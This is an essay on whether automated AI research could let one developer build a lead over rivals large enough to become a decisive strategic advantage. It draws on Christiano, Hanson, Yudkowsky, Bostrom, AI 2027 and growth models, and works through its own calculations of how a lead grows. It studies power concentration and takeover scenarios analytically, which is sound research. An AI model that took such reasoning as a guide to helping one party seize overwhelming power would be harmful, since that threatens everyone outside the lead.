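# Whether automated AI research can give one developer a lead that competition does not bound

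## Why competition is expected to keep AI leads small, and what that assumes

A lead in AI development is how far the developer with the most capable AI systems is ahead of other developers. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose systems, and they compete for customers, staff, money and computing hardware. The size of a lead matters to these companies commercially. It matters to everyone else because AI has so many uses that a large enough lead might let its holder overpower the rest of the world, economically or by force. Writers on the subject call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

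One common reason for doubting that any developer will get that far is competition. Rivals recruit from the same pool of scientists, read the same papers, order the same chips and ask the same investors for money. Competitive smoothing is the claim that competition for shared research inputs keeps any one developer's lead small and AI progress gradual. (A research input is anything that goes into producing AI advances: researchers' labour, computing power, data, known ideas, money.)

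The argument that competition keeps AI leads small developed when people did the research. AI systems now do some of it, and a developer that could run thousands or millions of AI researchers on its own machines might have a research workforce that rivals could not hire away. The question is how much competition would still limit leads in that case.

### Christiano's argument

*Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives the best-known version of this argument. It contrasts two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might arrive. In a "fast takeoff", AGI comes as a breakthrough within a small group. In a "slow takeoff", it comes as a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely, and predicted that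 world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be much faster than current growth, since output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that retells the argument.

The argument is that a slightly worse version of most technologies is easier to build, so if many people are trying and the worse version is almost as good, someone will build it first. In the case of AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent system before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. Christiano expected that earlier system to have already transformed the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better system would bring. Whoever builds the better system will therefore do so in a world that already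 has systems nearly as capable.

Christiano also made this argument in terms of money, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. If a developer can raise $X to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half of $X and train an AGI that could "merely radically transform the world", because that investor would collect six months of enormous profits. The argument also applies to force, since a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage and used it to seize what the would-be leader had.

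Sudden jumps do happen in technology, but the argument holds that they happen where few people were looking. An Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of a company that never set up a sales department. On the day it sets one up, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units, and an outsider might think the company had acquired some vast new ability. The jump is possible only if the company spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money. Christiano expects AI developers to ignore very little, because so much money will go into pursuing every improvement. He is not certain of this, and the post puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

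AI progress could be gradual even if one developer is far ahead. A single firm could build a slightly worse system in January and a better one in July, and every other developer might still be far behind. Christiano's description of a slow takeoff leaves room for this, since it allows the acceleration to happen inside one large firm. Gradual progress implies small leads only if another developer builds the slightly worse system, or at least could, which requires rivals with access to much the same inputs.

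### What rivals have to share

Four inputs carry most of the weight.

Researchers can change employers and take what they know with them. Much of what a leading developer knows is not written down, such as which settings keep a large training run stable and which promising ideas failed. A follower (a developer behind the leader that tries to catch up) can acquire a good deal of this knowledge by hiring one person who worked on the research. The follower pays a salary for knowledge that the leader paid for through both failed and successful experiments.

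Once a method is published, followers can usually implement it for far less than it cost to discover. Even an announcement without details helps rivals, because once they know that something works, they have a better idea of where to look. Economists call this a spillover, meaning that one developer's advance helps another progress without the first being fully paid for it.

If the leader and a follower can buy the same chips at about the same price, the leader's hardware advantage depends only on how many it bought and how early. A follower with enough money can match it once its own chips are delivered.

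Investors will back a second entrant, which is Christiano's $X argument seen from the follower's side. A leader's success shows investors that the product can be built and that customers will pay for it, so the next developer is a safer investment than the first was. A leader can outspend its rivals for long only if investors decline to fund those rivals.

These inputs also depend on one another. A follower with plenty of money and chips stays behind if it has nobody who knows how to use them, and so does one with excellent researchers but no machines. For competitive smoothing to work well, rivals therefore need reasonable access to all four inputs. A leader might hold them off with just one private input, meaning a research input that one developer has and that rivals cannot hire, buy or copy at a similar cost.

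Some recent data on released models fit the prediction that followers catch up, but don't show why they do. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares successive large language models from the same developers and finds that developers improve more in the capabilities where they lag. To test whether this happens because the developer's old model was weak or because a rival's was strong, the researchers predicted each new model's score in a capability from the old model's score and the best rival's score. The coefficient on the old model's score was 0.363, meaning that only about a third of an old weakness, measured against the developer's usual level in that capability, carried over to the new model. Some of that improvement may be noise, because a model that scores low by chance will tend to have a successor that scores higher. The coefficient on the rival's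 score was −0.078, with a standard error of 0.116, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The regression shows no sign that developers release stronger models when their rivals are stronger. One might have expected that pattern if followers were catching up mainly by absorbing what the leader had learned. The researchers point instead to shared tests, which give every developer similar incentives, and to diminishing returns, which may make early improvements easier than later ones. So at least part of the observed convergence might have little to do with shared inputs.

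### Two ways to measure a lead

Whether a lead is small depends on how it is measured. Developers and commentators usually measure leads in months, while customers and generals care about how much better one system is than another.

Lead in time is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. Lead in capability is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same date, on a stated measure. One convenient measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, reaching the same capability takes half as much computing power. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano proposed tracking AI progress in a similar way, by how fast the computing power needed for a task falls.

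Now suppose that efficiency grows threefold each year at both developers, and that the follower is four months behind. Four months is a third of a year, so the leader's efficiency exceeds the follower's by a factor of

$$3^{4/12} = 3^{1/3} \approx 1.44.$$

The follower needs about 44% more computing power to train an equally capable model. That is a handicap, but a well-funded follower could pay for it, and a customer comparing the two products might not notice much difference.

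How much a lead in time is worth depends on the rate of progress. If efficiency grew ninefold a year instead, the same four months would be worth a factor of about 2.08. The follower would take no longer than before to repeat the leader's work, but it would pay more than twice as much as the leader to train a model with the same result. So when progress speeds up, a constant lead in time can be a growing lead in capability, and evidence that rivals stay "only a few months behind" does not by itself show that the capability gap is staying small.

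### Researchers that a developer can copy

Christiano said in 2021 that he expected investment in AI to grow until it was limited essentially by the availability of skilled labour. If so, skilled labour would be the scarcest of the shared inputs and also the one that AI might supply.

AI research is labour-intensive, as Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out. Researchers have to think of a change to how a model learns, code it, run a small trial, work out why it failed, and try again. In automated AI research, AI systems do this research and engineering, with or without human direction. In practice, a developer connects a language model to a code editor and a computing cluster and gives it a goal, such as reaching the same test score with less training. The model reads the existing code and the records of earlier trials, writes a modified version, starts a short training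 run, and uses the result to choose the next change. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists designing experiments, analysing results and writing code among the ways companies may use AI in-house, and notes that several leading developers are pursuing these uses.

AI research can be automated to different degrees. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a mixture of human and AI labour in which better AI steadily reduces the human hours behind each breakthrough, perhaps eventually to none. In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* described the industry as partway there, with coding models that could debug themselves and improve their own architectures while people were still involved. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes full automation as "no-human-involved" research, where a system could plausibly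 build its own successor. He put the probability of this happening by the end of 2028 above 60%. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether using more AI in AI research makes progress accelerate or level off.

The differences between an AI researcher and a hired one matter most for the size of leads. A company that wants another good scientist has to find one, outbid competitors and wait for the newcomer to learn the job, then repeat the process for the next hire. A trained model is a file, so a developer can add another researcher for the cost of running another copy, and it can double its AI research staff almost immediately by doubling the machines it sets aside for them. Each copy already has the original's skills, and it cannot resign and take the leader's unpublished results to a rival. If the developer keeps the file on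 its own servers and sells no access to it, outsiders cannot use the model for their own research.

A developer that uses copies of an AI model as researchers is less limited by a shortage of people, but every copy needs computing power, which may also run short. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so ten thousand of them may produce fewer different ideas than one would expect from so many researchers. The people who build and supervise the system can still leave and take their knowledge of how to build one with them.

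A developer can choose to keep its better model secret, but it then gives up the revenue from selling it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "AI R&D": a system's ability to speed up or automate AI research, and a developer's internal use of the system for that purpose. A developer that sells a model with this ability lets its rivals use it for their own research. The developer then has an advantage in automated research only to the extent that its in-house model is better than the one it sells, or that it can afford to run more copies.

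Holding back a new capability may lengthen a developer's lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model of competing AI firms in which a new capability stays invisible to rivals, and earns nothing, until the firm deploys it. In the model, the longer the lag before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival can respond. Christiano's argument, by contrast, requires the investor to know that there is something worth raising half of $X for.

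Whether automated research undoes competitive smoothing comes down to three questions:

- **Is the input private?** Rivals may be able to build AI researchers of their own, rent the leader's, or imitate them from their published outputs. They may also be unable to get enough computing power to run them in comparable numbers.
- **How fast do rivals catch up?** A private input that followers can reproduce within weeks gives a short lead in time. What that is worth in capability depends on how fast the leader is moving meanwhile.
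- **Does the market still limit the lead?** A leader needs customers and investors to pay for its machines, and both can take their money to the follower. That restrains it less if it can finance its research without selling its best system.

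## The dispute over whether a self-improving project can keep its gains

People argued about self-improving projects well before AI systems could do useful research. Such a project improves its tools or its AI, then uses the improved version to make the next improvement faster. It may pull away from everyone else if the gains stay inside the project, but if they reach rivals through trade, copying or departing staff, the whole field speeds up and the project keeps a modest lead at best.

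### One project or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a self-improving project could keep its gains. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another and plans to spend millions improving them in a closed loop. It might sell a few minor patents, but it would keep its main improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

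The nearest real case of a self-improving project that Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone which tools would matter, and he had skilled people to build them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, which a closed project cuts itself off from.

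Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's team got nearly all of its technological progress from outside, including the chips and electricity that ran its software. If a project creates only 1% of the progress it uses, Yudkowsky pointed out, then making its own people 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. In general, if a project supplies a share *s* of the progress it uses and raises its own productivity by a proportion *g*, its overall progress speeds up by

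$$s \times g.$$

On this view, Engelbart failed because his *s* was tiny, and a project with a much larger *s* might do better. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to rewrite itself would be such a project. It could improve the system that makes the improvements, whereas people have improved their methods for thousands of years without redesigning the brain that applies them.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, and *k* is the average number of those neutrons that go on to split another atom. With *k* slightly below 1, the reaction levels off. In the first pile to sustain itself, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky did not think that using computers to design better computers had pushed *k* above 1, but he expected self-improving AI to do so.

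The share *s* also changes as a project speeds up, which the Engelbart example doesn't show. Suppose a developer makes one unit of progress a year and takes nine from outside. If automation makes its own research ten times as productive and outside progress stays the same, the developer makes ten of the nineteen units it uses. It goes from supplying a tenth of its progress to supplying more than half. This assumes that the contributions simply add up and that the developer doesn't run short of chips or experiments. A large enough productivity gain can therefore make a project much less dependent on everyone else's research.

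Whether rivals share in a project's gains depends on how much leaks to them. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead is smaller when competitors can see and copy one another's best work, when shared standards make copying easier, and when firms buy inputs from each other and so share in the winner's gains. It is larger when past wins help a competitor to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Hanson thought that the first form of life had eliminated every trace of its rivals, while farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

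Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about what chimpanzees show. Humans and chimpanzees parted only a few million years ago and share most of their genes, yet chimpanzees have had no part in human progress. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a small advantage in cognitive design can leave close relatives behind. Hanson replied that the species boundary had stopped useful genes from passing between the two species. Humans have no such boundary among themselves, and their innovations spread by imitation and communication as well as by displacement. This raises the question of what barrier would stop innovations from spreading among AIs.

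Yudkowsky answered that outsiders cannot simply adopt an improvement to an AI's mind, because humans have no way to install a better cortical algorithm. Hanson replied that other AIs might not have this difficulty, and asked why they would not soon acquire the improvement too.

When rival developers build similar systems, a better way to train one developer's large language model would probably work on another's, if the rival knew about it. The leader could still protect its gains by keeping the method secret or by moving too fast for copying to matter.

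Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of speed with a scenario that he did not endorse. Several countries are racing to run copies of human researchers on computers, and one team succeeds a day before the rest. The copies run at ten thousand times human speed, so the team gets more than a year of research every hour, which it can use to make the copies even faster. The team could publish its methods, but it would have to trust that no other team was holding back a trick of its own.

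He also said the scenario would fail if the first copies ran at a hundredth of human speed, because a day's lead would then be worth almost nothing. He said it would also fail if the teams traded so many results that most of each team's progress came from outside, because a 50% advantage at one team wouldn't compound much.

### A lag of months in a takeoff of weeks or decades

In a chapter on decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the comparison of speeds by comparing the lag between rival projects with the length of the takeoff. The takeoff is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past races for strategic technologies, such as nuclear weapons and satellites, the runner-up typically arrived a few months to a few years after the leader.

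If the follower is six months behind the leader and the takeoff lasts twenty years, the follower has been through nineteen and a half years of it when the leader finishes, and the two have had broadly similar systems for most of that time. With the same lag and a takeoff of four weeks, the leader finishes about five months before the follower begins. If the takeoff lasts one year, the leader is halfway through when the follower starts. Bostrom thought that takeoffs of this intermediate length could produce either outcome.

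The argument depends on the lag staying roughly constant during the takeoff. The lag shortens if the follower can copy the leader, and it may lengthen if the leader shuts the follower out.

A long takeoff keeps rivals close to the leader only if it has no very fast final stretch. If capability doubles once a year for twenty years, a developer six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival throughout. If capability doubles every month near the end, the same six-month lead makes the developer 64 times as capable at that point, however slowly the takeoff began.

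Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, used similar reasoning in an August 2019 blog post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He granted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage. At that pace, thirty years of industrial-era progress would take between about four months and three years. An ordinary lag between projects could then equal decades of nineteenth-century technological progress, and an army with weapons that far ahead of its enemy's would be hard to resist.

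The weakness in this argument is that lags may shrink. If AI speeds up everyone's research, it presumably speeds up reverse engineering and spying too. A three-year lag might become a few months, leaving the technological gap no bigger than before. After criticism from Christiano and others, Kokotajlo wrote that the original argument contained a big mistake, and he later recommended against including the post in a collection of the year's best.

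The retraction doesn't show that lags will shrink in proportion to everything else. Followers spend part of a lag working out what the leader did and writing the code to repeat it, which AI engineers could do quickly. They spend another part waiting for chips, buildings and new staff, which faster research does little to speed up. If waiting makes up most of the lag, the lag will shrink by a smaller factor than research speeds up, and the leader's advantage in capability will grow.

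### Jumps in a crowded field

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether one developer could still make a large gain that its industry hadn't already been approaching. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky again used the analogy of a nuclear pile, in which a *k* of 0.999 and one of 1.001 require almost the same design but produce enormously different output. He argued that a mediocre version might therefore precede a great one by only a month.

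Christiano replied that automated research should overtake human research when the two are about equally fast. Eventually AI will double the pace of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. If some system can run away in a day, then years earlier another could have run away in a month, and that one would have gone first. So he expected a runaway to begin slowly enough for people to notice, though the early systems that they noticed could still all belong to one developer.

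AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, performed far better than specialists expected. Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind was already the only developer that knew how to combine so many known techniques into something so complicated. Publishing a paper doesn't spread this kind of knowledge, because every technique in the paper may already be familiar.

Christiano attributed such jumps to uncrowded fields. He said DeepMind's AlphaGo had leapt ahead at the board game Go because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He expected AI to become an industry with trillions of dollars of research behind it, and thought nobody could make a similar leap in such an industry. He guessed that AI research then cost about $10 billion a year. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending to date jumped from $100 billion to $1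 trillion in one year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research and then suddenly started.

A developer may see its systems improve steadily from month to month while its rivals see nothing and then a large jump. When Yudkowsky described Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, as a leap, he was comparing it with the coding assistants that people could use before it, and he made clear that he did not mean earlier prototypes inside OpenAI.

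They also discussed the chip designer Nvidia, which Christiano thought was selling its graphics processors at about ten times cost. Yudkowsky said this was odd if competition erodes leads. Christiano answered that there had been little money in overtaking Nvidia until recently, and that Google had caught up quickly once it designed its own chips. He predicted that the markup would not last, but admitted that he had lost much the same bet the year before, when Nvidia's shares rose 70% and his other semiconductor shares rose 50%. Nvidia went on to dominate the market for AI chips. It is only one company, and it sells its chips to competing AI developers rather than keeping them for itself, but its lead has lasted longer than Christiano expected, even with a great deal of money at stake.

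### Two accounts of automated laboratories

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives figures for how such a lead might develop. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistance, and faster than its competitors' algorithms. The speed-up reaches threefold in January 2027. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder, but the speed-up is only fourfold because coding no longer limits its research. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a still better system, and the speed-up is about 50-fold. It would be higher if OpenBrain had more computing power for experiments.

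In the scenario, OpenBrain's lead in time stays small, partly because Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027. Its Chinese rival is still only about two months behind in the autumn. But at 50 times the normal pace, two months of research equals about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so OpenBrain's lead in capability is very large.

The size of that lead depends almost entirely on the factor of 50, which no one has observed. The pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in June 2025 that the timeline model accompanying the scenario had little support in theory or data. That objection concerns how soon the acceleration would come and leaves open whether a two-month lag would then be decisive.

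In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball (2026) considered a wider range of speed-ups. In February 2026, he expected the workforce of each leading American laboratory, counting AI systems, to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. He started from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency improves about fourfold a year with human researchers. He suggested that automation might raise that rate by a fifth or double it. In an extreme case, ten times as many researchers would find ten times as much. He thought this unlikely, since human researchers may already be finding most of the practical improvements. In his most pessimistic case, automated researchers make only discoveries that humans would have made anyway, but sooner.

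The table converts his figures into the value of a lead, assuming that the follower is four months behind and that both developers improve at the same rate.

| Effect of automation | Efficiency gain per year | Extra computing power the follower needs to match the leader |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4-fold | 59% |
| Gains rise by a fifth | 4.8-fold | 69% |
| Gains double | 8-fold | 100% |
| Gains rise tenfold | 40-fold | 242% |

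In the cases that Ball thought more realistic, the follower's handicap grows, but a rich company might still be able to afford it. Only the tenfold case comes close to making the handicap unaffordable, and even that case is far milder than the scenario in *AI 2027*.

Ball thought automation could change how AI companies compete, but he did not predict who would gain. Several of his observations suggest that one company would struggle to keep the benefit to itself. Every leading laboratory has automated research on its public roadmap, so rivals should be building their own automated research workforces at about the same time. The models he was writing about were good at code but poor at generating interesting hypotheses, which left each laboratory dependent on its best people. If computing power stays scarce, those people will also keep arguing about which experiments get it.

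The shared timetable helps a follower less if new models come out more often. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball (2026) gave a cautious forecast that noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months, compared with every three or four when he wrote. A follower three months behind would then be about two models behind instead of one. In his most optimistic case, superintelligence arrives between a few months and a couple of years after automated research starts in earnest. Since this would happen almost entirely out of public view, he wanted independent organisations to verify the laboratories' claims, and suggested that these organisations also report to the government on competition between AI companies.

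A member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, commented under Ball's essay that the intelligence explosion had not begun. The commenter put the overall speed-up from current systems at less than 50%, a little below the scenario's figure for early 2026, because AI could do some parts of research but not nearly all of it. The group expected the pace to rise dramatically at around full automation, which it thought was probably still some years away. On that view, a modest speed-up today is weak evidence about how large a lead could become later, but the decisive part of the *AI 2027* account remains a forecast.

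### What measurement could settle

The participants agree on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that a private advantage compounds poorly when most of a project's progress comes from outside it. Christiano accepted that a sudden change in spending, or in the use of AI for research, could produce a jump. Much of their disagreement is therefore factual: how much automation speeds up research, how much of a developer's progress is its own, and how long an advance takes to reach a rival. Researchers could measure all of these, at least roughly, if developers shared the relevant records.

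The dispute is also about which past cases resemble automated AI research, and better measurements won't easily settle that. Hanson compared the arrival of AI with the arrival of farming and industry, when techniques leaked and many groups prospered. Yudkowsky compared it with the arrival of humans. Christiano's objection, repeated in Yudkowsky and Christiano, is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being useful in the way that humans turned out to be. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

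He may well be right about that, but the human case is much weaker evidence about the size of a lead between companies. Chimpanzees could not copy what made humans different, whereas a rival laboratory has researchers with the same training and can hire from the leader.

Business history is just as hard to interpret. Yudkowsky asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. A defender of gradual progress can answer that Amazon succeeded in a niche that others had neglected. But a defender could say this after almost any surprise, because people can define a field however they like. When the Wright brothers succeeded, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. The history of crowded fields is evidence about AI only if someone says beforehand what the field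 is and how crowded it is.

Engelbart's team is still the closest of these precedents, since it built tools in order to build better tools. But it produced only perhaps a hundredth of the progress it relied on, and it did not gain a growing lead over other groups. A laboratory whose AI systems do most of its research could produce a far larger share of its own progress, though it would still buy its chips from the same few suppliers as its rivals.

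## What growth models say about a head start

Economists use a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and several groups have adapted it to AI developers that automate their own research. Adding a second developer to the equation shows what a head start of a few months might be worth.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

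$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

For AI, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $dA/dt$ is the speed at which it rises, and $R$ is current research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly improvements become harder to find.

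Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g$:

$$g = \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

More research effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it, because the easy improvements have gone. Growth stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast. That happens when $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency, so that

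$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

This ratio, $r$, is the returns to research effort. If $r$ is 1, a developer has to triple its research effort every year to keep tripling its efficiency. If $r$ is 2, it only has to multiply its effort by about 1.7 each year.

No company can triple its human research staff every year for long. It may be able to do so with AI researchers, because better algorithms make them cheaper to run. If a model comes to need half as much computing power, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same machines. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that research effort therefore rises in proportion to efficiency, $R = kA$. The growth rate is then

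$$g = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $r$ is above 1, $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

The assumption that greater efficiency adds to research effort is easiest to defend when efficiency means the cost of running a model, because the developer can then run more copies. When it means the cost of training one, an improvement gives the developer a better model instead. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) assume that better models add to research effort in the same proportion, but they admit that this is questionable. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

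*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a single profit-maximising developer and treats efficiency and capability as separate improvements. Greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, which gives the developer more AI labour, while greater capability leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks depend on one another, slow progress on the human-only tasks holds back the rest. While such tasks remain, a leader with plenty of AI researchers still depends on people whom its rivals could hire.

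### A follower four months behind

Most growth models of automated research contain only one $A$. They treat the whole field, or one developer, as a single actor, so they do not show which developer gains when research speeds up. The calculation below adds a second developer. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Suppose the leader automates all its research at time zero, when its efficiency is 1 and is growing threefold a year. Let $\lambda - \beta$ be 0.5, so that the growth rate is

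$$g = \ln 3 \cdot A^{0.5}$$

per year. (Growth at a steady rate of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, triples efficiency in a year.) Solving for efficiency at time $t$, in years, gives

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \frac{\ln 3}{2}\,t\right)^{2}}.$$

The follower has the same machines and equally good researchers, and it reaches every stage four months after the leader. Neither developer learns anything from the other. The follower's efficiency at any moment is therefore $A(t - \tfrac{1}{3})$, and its lag stays at four months.

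| Years since the leader automated | Leader's pace, compared with the start | Leader's efficiency, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 1.75 | 26 | 33 |

The lead is four months in every row, but after 21 months the follower would need 33 times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model.

In the last row, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 1.82 years, which cannot happen, so something has to slow the leader before then. If the leader slows after 18 months, the gap may never get much beyond fourfold.

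A head start loses value if $r$ is below 1. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to −0.5 makes growth slow as efficiency rises, and the gap falls from 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold over two years. The follower is still four months behind, but the leader's efficiency has grown by a smaller factor in those four months.

The gap can also grow without continuing acceleration if automation raises the pace of progress in one jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Leading companies employ thousands. If $\lambda$ were one third, a thousandfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times as fast, and with $r$ exactly 1, progress would stay at that pace.

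The leader gets its jump four months before the follower does. Once both have automated, each is improving at ten times the old rate, and the leader's efficiency exceeds the follower's by a factor of

$$3^{10/3} \approx 39.$$

Almost all of this gap opens during the four months when only the leader has automated researchers. So the date a rival automates could matter as much as whether research keeps accelerating afterwards. The calculation leaves out the computing power those researchers would need for experiments, and that need may make a tenfold jump impossible.

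### When the follower learns from the leader

Followers usually do learn from leaders. Let $G$ be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's efficiency and the follower's. The leader's own research raises its efficiency at a rate $g_L$, and the follower's own research raises its efficiency at a rate $g_F$. Suppose also that spillovers close the log gap at a rate $s$. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = g_L - g_F - sG.$$

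When the gap is small, the follower has little to learn and the leader pulls away. As the gap grows, the follower gains more from each month of copying, until the gap settles at

$$G = \frac{g_L - g_F}{s}.$$

Suppose a follower's own research triples its efficiency every year, so $g_F = \ln 3$, and spillovers alone would halve the log gap every four months, so $s$ is about 2.08 per year. A leader whose research is twice as fast ends up with 1.7 times the follower's efficiency, a lead of 2.9 months. If the leader's research is ten times as fast, it ends up with about 116 times the follower's efficiency, but a lead of only 5.2 months.

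The lead in time is the log gap divided by the leader's growth rate:

$$\frac{G}{g_L} = \frac{1}{s}\left(1 - \frac{g_F}{g_L}\right).$$

Leakage at a fixed rate limits the lead in time to $1/s$, or about 5.8 months, however fast the leader becomes, but it does not limit the lead in capability.

In the tenfold case, the follower improves as fast as the leader once the gap between them stabilizes. But nine tenths of its progress, measured on a log scale, comes from the leader's advances. If it lost access to them, it would quickly fall further behind.

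The follower may automate too. Suppose its research becomes five times as fast as before while the leader's becomes ten times as fast. The leader is again twice as fast as the follower and again 2.9 months ahead, but its efficiency is now about 14 times the follower's. This gap is smaller than the 116-fold gap the follower would face without automation, but still larger than the earlier 1.7-fold gap.

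All of this assumes that leakage continues at its original speed. If AI also speeds up copying, $s$ rises. The next table compares three possibilities, holding the follower's own research at its original pace.

| Time for spillovers to halve the log gap | Leader twice as fast | Leader ten times as fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays at four months | 1.7-fold (2.9 months) | 116-fold (5.2 months) |
| Shrinks with the square root of the leader's relative speed | 1.5-fold (2.0 months) | 4.5-fold (1.6 months) |
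| Shrinks in proportion to the leader's relative speed | 1.3-fold (1.4 months) | 1.6-fold (0.5 months) |

If leakage speeds up as much as the leader does, the gap can never exceed 1.7-fold. Kokotajlo overlooked this possibility in 2019. But leakage has to speed up a lot to have this effect. In the middle row, leakage is more than three times as fast as before when the leader is ten times as fast, and the gap is still 4.5-fold.

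The equation also assumes that a follower learns in proportion to how much it has left to learn. This may not hold when the gap is very large, because the follower might lack the computing power to use what it has learned or the knowledge to understand it. In that case, the 116-fold figure for the gap would be too low.

### Estimates of the returns to research

How far these gaps could grow depends first on whether $r$ is above 1. To estimate this, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares growth in AI efficiency with growth in the number of researchers who produced it. Efficiency probably grew faster, which would put $r$ above 1. The analysis holds hardware fixed, so any acceleration has to come from software.

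Forethought's estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, though some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models, as a compromise between two imperfect estimates.

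In the same analysis, close to half of algorithm families, including many unrelated to AI, showed essentially no improvement on large problems over several decades. AI has improved much faster so far, but an automated researcher working on a mature method may still find little left to improve.

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of $r$ by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If $r$ stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

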